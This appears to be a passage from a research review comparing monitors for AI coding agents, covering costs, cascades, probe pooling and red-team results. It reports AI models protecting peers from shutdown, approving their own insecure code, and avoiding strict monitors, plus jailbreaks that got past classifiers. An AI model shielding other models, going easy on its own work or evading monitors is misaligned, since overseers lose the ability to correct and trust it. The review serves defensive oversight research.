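Many companies want a monitor to enforce their own rules, which can change from month to month. General models can read such rules but don't always apply them well. When *SafePyramid* (2026) put the policy in the prompt, strong models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6 scored only a little above 50% on its main measure. A small model can also learn to apply rules it receives at the time of use, rather than a fixed list, if its training includes many different policies. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes a model with 4 billion parameters that scored 88.2 on rules supplied this way, just behind a general model with 26 billion, which scored 88.8.

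### What carries over to code

Some of a coding agent's output is ordinary text, such as chat messages and code comments. The moderation results should apply fairly directly to this text, and a small classifier is a sensible choice. The same is probably true of personal data that an agent might copy into a file or send elsewhere. Minko and colleagues' system uses fixed rules to find card and phone numbers, and uses the encoder only for names and addresses.

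Harmful actions are a less certain case. An operator can write a fairly stable list of them, as Anthropic did for auto mode, and a small classifier could learn to recognise a command that deletes a database. But auto mode's misses mostly came from misjudging what the user had agreed to, and a monitor can't determine that from a list of dangerous commands.

A more basic difference between harmful text and flawed code is that a moderator only has to recognise what kind of text it is reading, while a code reviewer has to know whether the details are right. Waibl and colleagues didn't check whether the answers in their harmful set were factually correct, because dangerous advice is still recognisable when its details are wrong. Huang and colleagues' classifiers failed at judging whether the details of code were right.

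Instructions for a crime don't usually become harder to recognise when a more skilled writer produces them, so a small classifier can moderate the output of a much more capable model. But better programmers leave fewer obvious mistakes, and Li found that fixed judges accepted more wrong patches from stronger coding agents. A classifier's 95% score on harmful text is therefore not evidence that it would find the flaws in a code specialist's work.

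## What does each monitor cost, and does combining them help?

Having a second, similarly capable model check everything an agent does could double the cost of running the agent, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) note in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. OpenAI monitors all tool use by GPT-6 Astra outside the company for misaligned behaviour, "with significant compute cost", according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

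### What an operator pays for

A monitor uses computation, can make the agent wait, and can take up people's time with false alarms. Most monitors also need labelled examples, rules or specifications before they are useful.

| | Computation per check | Delay | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Almost none, if the agent's activations are available | Usually a fraction of a second | Labelled examples, and retraining for each new agent model |
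| Trained classifier | Low | Usually well under a second | Labelled examples, and more for each new kind of offence |
| General monitor | High | Under a second to many seconds | Written instructions |
| Static analyser | No language model needed | Grows with the size of the project | Rules, often adjusted to the project |
| Formal verification | Low to check a proof, high to find one | Long if the proof takes many attempts | A specification for each component |

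Where people review the alarms, their time is probably the largest cost. Suppose a general monitor checks 10,000 sessions at one cent each, roughly what the GPT-5.4 judge cost in Belenky and colleagues' experiment. The checks cost $100. If 1% of the sessions raise a false alarm and each takes 15 minutes to review, the middle of the range at Tencent, the reviews take 25 hours and cost $1,600 at the median pay of an American software engineer, about $64 an hour. Running several more model calls on an alarm before showing it to a person is therefore worth the money.

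False alerts from static analysers can take many hours to review. In Sajadi and colleagues' test, CodeQL's ten noisiest rules raised about 116 false alerts per project version, which would take 19 to 39 hours to review at Tencent's pace.

With formal verification, most of the human work comes earlier, when an expert writes or checks the specification. A policy of refusing all unproved code also produces false alarms, because it blocks correct programs that the model failed to prove.

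Delay matters most when a monitor has to approve an action before it runs. Trained classifiers tend to be faster than general models, as BELLS-O found. Figures in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* by Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026) imply that a small classifier needs at most about 40 milliseconds per verdict on a current Nvidia chip. Their company expects to cut this to a millisecond with a chip it hasn't built yet.

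### How a probe works

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates the list in every layer. The model computes these numbers anyway to produce its output, so a monitor that reads them adds very little computation.

The simplest kind is a linear probe. It multiplies each activation (h) by a fixed weight (w), adds up the results and adds a constant (b):

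sum = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Suppose a token had only three activations, 2, −1 and 0.5, and the probe's weights were 0.8, 0.3 and −0.4, with a constant of −0.5. The sum would be 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.6. The logistic function, 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−sum)), turns this into a score between 0 and 1, here about 0.65. Real probes do the same with thousands of activations per token. Training sets the weights and the constant and leaves the main model unchanged.

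*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe reading 4,096 activations in each of 46 layers needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

The probe produces a score for every token, but the operator needs one verdict on the whole text. Combining the scores is called pooling, and the method makes a big difference. Suppose three tokens in a row score 1 in a text of 1,000 tokens, and the rest score 0. The mean is 0.003, which looks harmless. A moving average reacts more strongly:

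new average = 0.5 × current score + 0.5 × previous average

Over the three tokens it rises to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875, and the probe outputs the highest value it reached. Another method, attention pooling, learns a second set of weights for how much each token counts.

### How much accuracy does the saving cost?

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic compared probes with separate classifiers for detecting prompts that sought information about biological weapons. The training data consisted of about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmless. The separate classifiers came from the same model family as the main model and cost between 0.6% and 25% as much to run.

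A probe with a moving average performed slightly better than the classifier that added 2% to compute, and it added almost no compute itself. With the mean instead, the probe did worse than even the smallest classifier. The team also retrained just the last layer of the main model as a classifier. It slightly outperformed the classifier that added 25%, and retraining more layers brought no clear improvement. Anthropic keeps its models' designs secret, so its compute figures for the probe (0.1%) and the single layer (4.25%) are only illustrative.

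The retrained layer did well on new kinds of prompt even though it fitted the training data no better than much smaller classifiers did. The team attributes this to what the large model has already computed. This could help in overseeing a code specialist, because a probe can use the specialist's own processing of a program, which a weaker model might be unable to reproduce. But the Anthropic study concerned dangerous requests and doesn't show that a probe could find flaws in code.

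This advantage also has a theoretical limit. A model computes its activations from the text it has read, so they can't contain information that isn't in that text. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows that an ideal reader of the same text could do at least as well as a probe. In practice, a probe may still be much better than any text monitor the operator can afford.

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) looked for conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. They trained probes on synthetic conversations and tested them on six other datasets. The best probes, with a mean AUROC above 0.91, performed about as well as language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters and needed roughly a millionth of the computation.

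At a false-positive rate of 1%, however, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes cases and the best language model 55%, so neither is good enough to use alone. The probe sometimes reacted to single words, for instance flagging a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors". Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would be used improved its results.

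Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) found a smaller gap on harmful answers in *When Do Model Internals Help?* The best probe had an AUROC of 0.982, compared with 0.996 for a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard. Qwen3Guard needed about 760,000 times as much extra computation as another of the team's probes, which scored 0.971.

### Long inputs and long sessions

A coding session can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, so a probe for coding agents has to work on long texts. Kramár and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind with probes that read Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations and looked for requests to carry out cyberattacks. Except where the table notes otherwise, they trained the probes only on shorter inputs. The test included inputs of up to about a million tokens:

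| Monitor | Harmful long inputs missed | Ordinary long inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe | 88% | 0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Selected probe | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as monitor | 6.1% | 0.7% |

Averaging a probe's scores over a whole input hides a short harmful passage. Taking the highest moving average instead makes false alarms more likely on longer texts, which give more chances for a high score by accident. The probe the team selected for further tests uses attention to pool scores within ten-token windows, then takes the highest window score. Training on long inputs also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

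No monitor was best in every setting. The selected probe missed 26% of harmful multi-turn conversations, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14%. Google has since put probes of this kind into its public Gemini products.

The test closest to a coding agent's work is in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* by Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) at Reflection AI. Their probe has about 350,000 parameters and keeps a running memory of the session. They trained it on over a million labelled passages from agents' sessions to recognise misuse for hacking. With thresholds meant to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while Kimi K3 caught 72.7% by reading the text.

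The difference nearly disappears when the monitors are scored on whole sessions. The probe flagged 94.1% of sessions containing something harmful and Kimi K3 flagged 92.6%, with about the same share of false alarms. The probe was therefore mainly better at showing where the harm occurred, which helps if the operator wants to stop the agent at that point. It also had the advantage of being trained on labels made the same way as the test labels, while Kimi K3 had only written instructions. The probe's lead disappeared on single requests from an outside benchmark.

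Alfano and colleagues also measured how much the probe slows the system. When it ran on the same four chips as the main model, it cut tokens produced per second by 4.8% with 64 users at once, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe a fifth chip reduced the loss in tokens per second to 0.6%, but required 25% more chips.

Running many probes at once needn't slow a model much. In *GateWatch*, Spanioli and David (2026) ran 1,000 probes, each a very small classifier, on a model's activations, and the model kept 97% to 98% of its normal speed. An operator could run a probe for every known offence, but the false alarms would add up. If each probe wrongly flagged one harmless session in a thousand and the errors were independent, 1,000 probes would flag 63% of harmless sessions.

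Setting the threshold takes data too. In one of Gao's tests, a probe with an AUROC of 0.92 caught none of 38 unsafe cases at a threshold meant to keep false alarms at 5%. With two other monitors, thresholds meant to keep false alarms at 10% produced rates of 19% to 20%.

An operator who sets a monitor's threshold at the highest score among n harmless sessions needs at least 59 sessions to be 95% confident that the true false-positive rate is no more than 5%. If the rate were higher, the chance that all n sessions would score at or below the threshold would be less than 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 59. The same confidence requires 299 sessions for a limit of 1% and nearly 3,000 for 0.1%. The sessions must also be independent and resemble those in actual use.

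### The arithmetic of a cascade

A probe can be too inaccurate to block an agent by itself and still be a good first stage in a cascade. If the first stage passes on a share f of cases, the average cost per check is:

cost = first-stage cost + f × second-stage cost

Take a probe that costs 0.1% as much as the main model and a second monitor that costs 25%. If the probe passes on 5% of cases, the cascade costs 0.1% + 0.05 × 25% = 1.35% of the main model's cost. Running the second monitor on everything would cost 25%, more than 18 times as much. (Harmful cases are usually so rare that f is practically the share of harmless cases passed on.)

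Nearly all of that 1.35% comes from the second stage, so a probe that used less compute would save almost nothing. When the first stage uses much more compute, it can account for most of the total. Anthropic's first cascade in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, built to block help with weapons of mass destruction, began with a small model that used a third as much compute as the second stage and passed on about 10% of traffic. The cascade used 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute needed to run the second stage on everything, and the first stage accounted for 77% of that.

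Anthropic then replaced the small model with a probe that passed on 5.5% of exchanges. By the formula, the cost should fall from 0.43 to about 0.055, a factor of eight, and Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report the same reduction. The new system costs about a fortieth as much as an earlier one that used a single classifier to read every exchange. In a month-long trial on real traffic, it would have refused 0.05% of requests, compared with 0.038% for the single classifier.

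The saving comes with lower recall, because the second stage never sees the bad cases that the first stage misses. If the first stage catches 95% of bad cases and the second would catch 90% of them on its own, the cascade catches 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%, assuming independent errors. Without that assumption, the figure ranges from 85%, if the two stages never miss the same case, to 90%, if the second misses every case that the first misses.

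A first stage therefore needs a low threshold. McKenzie and colleagues' probe caught only 43% of cases at a 1% false-positive rate, and no second stage could recover the other 57%. They suggest accepting a false-positive rate of 20% to 40% from the probe, since its recall is much better at those rates. Even if the probe sent 30% of cases to the second stage, the cascade in the example would cost only 7.6% as much as the main model.

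### Why it helps when monitors make different mistakes

A cascade blocks a harmless case only if both stages are wrong about it. Suppose the second monitor alone has 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 1%, and the first stage catches 95% of bad cases and passes on 5% of harmless ones. With one bad case in a thousand, the results are:

| | Recall | False-positive rate | Alarms that are correct |
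|---|---|---|---|
| Second monitor alone | 90% | 1% | 8% |
| Cascade, independent errors | 85.5% | 0.05% | 63% |
| Cascade, first stage passes on everything the second would flag | 90% | 1% | 8% |

If the monitors' errors are independent, the cascade loses 4.5 points of recall but removes 95% of the false alarms. The operator can then lower the second monitor's threshold to recover some recall and still have fewer false alarms than before. If both monitors make the same mistakes, the first stage saves computation but doesn't make the alarms more reliable.

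Some evidence suggests that probes and text monitors make different mistakes. In the 2025 Anthropic study, a cascade was sometimes slightly more accurate than its expensive second stage alone. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues think the first stage screened out many cases the second would have wrongly flagged, but few it would have rightly flagged. In the later Anthropic study, two text classifiers' scores agreed more closely with each other than a probe's scores did with a text classifier's. This fits the results on teams of code reviewers, where copies of one model added little.

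The Gemini study also found a gain from combining monitors. Its cascade uses the probe's result when the score is very high or very low and sends only the uncertain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash. With about 8% of cases sent on, it made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone. The study also reports beating Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost, which would require sending on far fewer cases. These gains are uncertain because the error bars are wide. McKenzie and colleagues' cascades matched some language models at a third to a half of the cost but didn't beat the strongest one tested.

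Auto mode's quick verdict and reasoning step work on the same principle, even though a single model does both.

A cascade is the wrong design when the first stage finds only a small share of the problems. CodeQL caught about a third of the flawed programs written by GPT-4o. Assuming independent errors, if a reviewer with 60% recall checked only the code CodeQL flagged, the pair would catch 0.34 × 0.60 = 20% of the flawed programs. If both checked everything and either could raise an alarm, they would catch 1 − 0.66 × 0.40 = 74%. However, that means paying for the reviewer on every change. It also combines their false alarms, so if the tool wrongly flagged 11% of harmless changes and the reviewer 10%, together they would flag about 20%. For flaws in code, combining different kinds of monitor is more useful for raising recall than for saving money.

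### When there are no activations to read

Only Anthropic and OpenAI can run probes on the models behind Claude Code and Codex, because companies that use these tools receive the models' output but never see their internals.

An outside company could feed the agent's text to an open model on its own computers and probe that model instead. Guan and colleagues did this in one experiment, with a 32-billion-parameter model reading the finished conversations of smaller ones. But running the second model on all of the text removes most of the saving. The probe would also depend on the open model's ability to follow the code, which may be well below a specialist's.

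Someone who runs the agent on their own computers may still need extra software to read its internal states. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) explains that the popular serving program vLLM gave no access to important internal states without such software. Several teams have since written it, including Alfano and colleagues, and *Undercurrent* (2026) presents another example.

A probe also works only on the model it was built for, so when the developer replaces the agent's model, the operator has to train a new probe and set a new threshold. The operator can often reuse the labelled examples. Alfano and colleagues, for example, trained their probe partly on sessions by other models, which they ran through the model they were probing to get its activations.

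## Which monitor holds up when something tries to get past it?

Most accuracy figures for monitors are averages over a fixed set of test cases. A miss rate of 1% means that the monitor let through one bad case in a hundred from that set. Someone who wants to get past the monitor doesn't pick cases at random, and can try again after each failure. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be:

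1 − 0.99ᵏ

That is 63% after 100 attempts and almost 100% after 1,000. Real attempts aren't independent, so the true chance can be lower if an opponent repeats failed ideas, or higher if they learn from their failures. Either way, a monitor's average accuracy is a poor guide to its worst-case accuracy, which is its accuracy on the cases an opponent would choose. For most monitors nobody can measure the worst case directly, so testers can only report how hard people tried to get past the monitor and how often they succeeded.

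### Attackers and the monitored model

An outside attacker is a person who wants a model to do something its developer forbids. Attackers can make thousands of attempts, and one success may be enough.

The monitored model usually gets fewer attempts at a given task, but it writes much of what the monitor reads. It can also get past the monitor without intending to deceive anyone. When developers train a model with an automatic grader, training reinforces whatever the grader accepts, including wrong answers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) mentions a case at Anthropic in which a grader model accepted a wrong answer. Over a long training run, reinforcing such errors can have the same effect as a patient attacker.

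A monitor's success at stopping hostile instructions from outsiders is weak evidence that it can catch a model that hides its intentions, and the reverse is also true. OpenAI's Auto-review, for example, is meant to do the first but not the second.

### What each family relies on

A trained classifier relies on a case's resemblance to its training data, and attempts to evade it tend to produce cases that don't resemble that data. Even without an opponent, the Gleipnir monitors caught far less of the misbehaviour when it was of an unfamiliar kind. Developers can retrain a classifier to fix each new weakness only after someone has found it.

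A general monitor judges each case by reading it, so it can recognise an offence that nobody has labelled, but an opponent may have written part of what it reads. In BELLS-O, general models caught fewer disguised requests than undisguised ones. After Anthropic improved auto mode, it still missed 7% of Apollo Research's attacks.

A static analyser applies its rules the same way every time, so the operator and anyone else who has the rules can predict its answers.

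A proof relies on the specification and the checker. If the checker has no serious bug, everything the specification covers holds for every input, including those no attacker has thought of yet. Average and worst-case accuracy are then the same, and no classifier or general model offers a comparable guarantee.

If the code specialist also writes the specification, however, it has an incentive to make the specification weak, because one that requires almost nothing is the easiest to satisfy.

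### Constitutional Classifiers++ under attack

The most thorough evidence on trained monitors under attack comes from Constitutional Classifiers++, Anthropic's cascade for blocking help with weapons. When its probe passes on an exchange, the second-stage classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, doesn't simply overrule the probe, because the system combines their scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

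The extra computation comes to about 1% when the system guards Claude Opus 4.0, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

Cunningham and colleagues had people attack this system and three earlier designs. Participants tried to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. The team counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the eight, with answers at least half as detailed as those of an unguarded model. Compute is relative to the oldest design:

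| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts | Compute | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

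Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. The one vulnerability took 30 hours to find, and nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that works on all eight questions.

This is a strong result, but it doesn't prove that the final system is the most robust of the four. If it were no better than the oldest design, 198,000 attempts would have turned up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The team also changed the questions and the reward scheme between rounds. The evidence that the system uses far less compute is much stronger.

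Whether testers find a universal jailbreak depends a lot on who the testers are, as the cascade of two classifiers shows. Participants in the reward programme did not find one for that system, but outside experts did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Anthropic also reports that the new system refused 87% less often than the first published version, which had a refusal rate of 0.38%. The new system refused about a third less often than the oldest design in the table, but more often than the two designs in between.

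Anthropic argues that a model's internal states are much harder for attackers to manipulate than its output. In a test on about 7,000 recorded attacks, the best probe let only about 1.4% succeed, nearly matching the Haiku classifier. But the attackers were presumably targeting earlier systems that had no probe. The red-teaming of the final system is better evidence, though it tested the probe and classifier together.

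### Three days after release

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is a test case closer to code, because its classifiers are meant to stop people using the model for hacking. SC Media reports that participants in a public reward programme made about 100,000 attempts to jailbreak it, spending an estimated 1,000 hours. They found two jailbreaks that worked on specific tasks but no universal one.

Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026. On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls on it after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past its safeguards, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) plays down the danger because several less capable models could find the same software flaws. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases, and restored access on 1 July.

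The 99% measures accuracy on a method the developers already knew about, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would do against a new one. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic had already set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a small lapse would be less likely to let something dangerous through. In a coding tool, this kind of robustness disrupts legitimate work, since ordinary security work can look a lot like an attack.

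Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models in November so that safety measures could keep up.

### Should a model watch its own kind?

People disagree about which general model should watch a powerful agent. One OpenAI researcher favours using mainly the company's strongest models, with older ones also reading the same sessions. One reason is that the misbehaviour OpenAI sees is mostly an excessive drive to finish the task rather than a plot. Critics reply that a model may share the faults of similar models, or may choose not to report them.

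The first worry doesn't require any bad intent. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. If they wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then:

both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each wrongly accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, 4% of false claims would get past both. With a correlation of 0.36, the average for models from the same family in one of the tests, 9.8% would. Lowering the correlation to 0.26, the average for models from different families, reduces this to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but replacing one model with another that wrongly accepts only 10% of false claims reduces it to 6.3%.

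The measurements are consistent with this arithmetic. Across 15 open models and five datasets, pairs from different families jointly accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. Under another way of reading the models' verdicts, pairs from different families did worse, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. This supports the OpenAI researcher, because a more accurate monitor helps more than one from a different family.

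But the most accurate monitors may also be the most likely to share a strong agent's mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among accurate models, and among models from the same developer or with the same base design. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy.

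Adding more models doesn't solve the problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the errors of nine judges had an average correlation of 0.391. The number of independent judges that would be worth as much is:

9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would have been expected. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting couldn't identify which one. When models failed, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

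Models from different companies can also make very similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 for forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, while human forecasters typically show 0.1 to 0.3. None of these experiments had one model check another's code. Gorbett and colleagues, who tested models on fixed claims, think errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's output.

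### Leniency towards itself and other models

A model can be lenient about its own work without planning to be. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate code and actions, either in a fresh conversation or in the one where the model had produced them. On fixes for real software issues, AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh conversation, 0.92 when the rating came in a later turn of the same conversation, and 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the code in a single answer. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve an insecure change when it appeared as the model's own earlier work.

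Telling a model in a fresh conversation that it had written the code made little difference, so being named as the author isn't what causes the bias. Using a separate conversation largely avoids it. Operators could easily overlook the bias, however, because it mostly disappeared when the monitor rated prepared examples by another model. More reasoning didn't reliably reduce it.

A monitor might also deliberately shield the model it oversees, which would be more serious, though there is less direct evidence for it. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, all eight models tested acted to protect another model from shutdown without being told to, at rates of up to 99% in some conditions. The researchers suggested to Fortune (2026) that models may have a general aversion to harming other agents, or may be copying patterns in human data.

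The experiment used shutdown scenarios rather than monitoring tasks, so the rates don't show how often a monitor would hide what it saw. The models in the experiment also had past dealings with the other model, whereas a monitor usually has none with the agent it watches. The study is still a good reason to test monitors when their reports have consequences for another model, as well as on labelled records.

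Agents shouldn't choose who checks them, either. In *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), models that were required or given an incentive to call a monitor tended to avoid strict ones. They almost never called the most senior human reviewers.

### Are other kinds of monitor more independent?

There is some evidence that combining different kinds of monitor helps more than combining different models. Probes and text classifiers seem to make different mistakes, and Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a text classifier together stopped more recorded attacks than two text classifiers did.

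Gorbett and colleagues seem to find the opposite, since the errors of probes on two models were at least as correlated as the errors in the models' written verdicts. But they paired two probes, while the Anthropic team paired a probe with a monitor that reads text. Both results are consistent with monitors of different kinds being more independent than monitors of the same kind.

A small classifier is not necessarily independent of larger models, because developers often train classifiers on a larger model's labels, as with Gleipnir. The classifier can then repeat that model's mistakes and add its own.

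Formal tools should, in principle, be the most independent monitors, because a proof checker doesn't learn from text and so shouldn't share a language model's misconceptions about a program. But if the model that writes the specification misunderstands the request in the same way as the model that writes the code, the checker will accept the shared mistake. Nobody seems to have measured how often static analysers miss the same flaws as a general monitor reading the same code.

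There also appears to be no published test of all three families on the same code under the same pressure. Anthropic's red-teaming covered trained classifiers and text about weapons. The outside tests of auto mode and Auto-review covered general monitors and agents' actions. The studies of formal proof measured success at ordinary tasks. Comparing a vulnerability rate from Anthropic's red-teaming with a miss rate from the outside tests would be meaningless, because the attackers, goals and number of attempts all differed.

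A fair test would need components whose specifications people had checked, code from one specialist model, and the same number of attempts against each monitor. It would also have to count the correct programs each monitor rejected, because otherwise a proof requirement that blocked nearly everything would look perfect. Such a test could compare the kinds of monitor only on flaws in code, since proofs don't cover an agent's actions. For monitors already in use, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes that outside evaluators verify the accuracy figures developers report and test whether agents can escape monitoring altogether.
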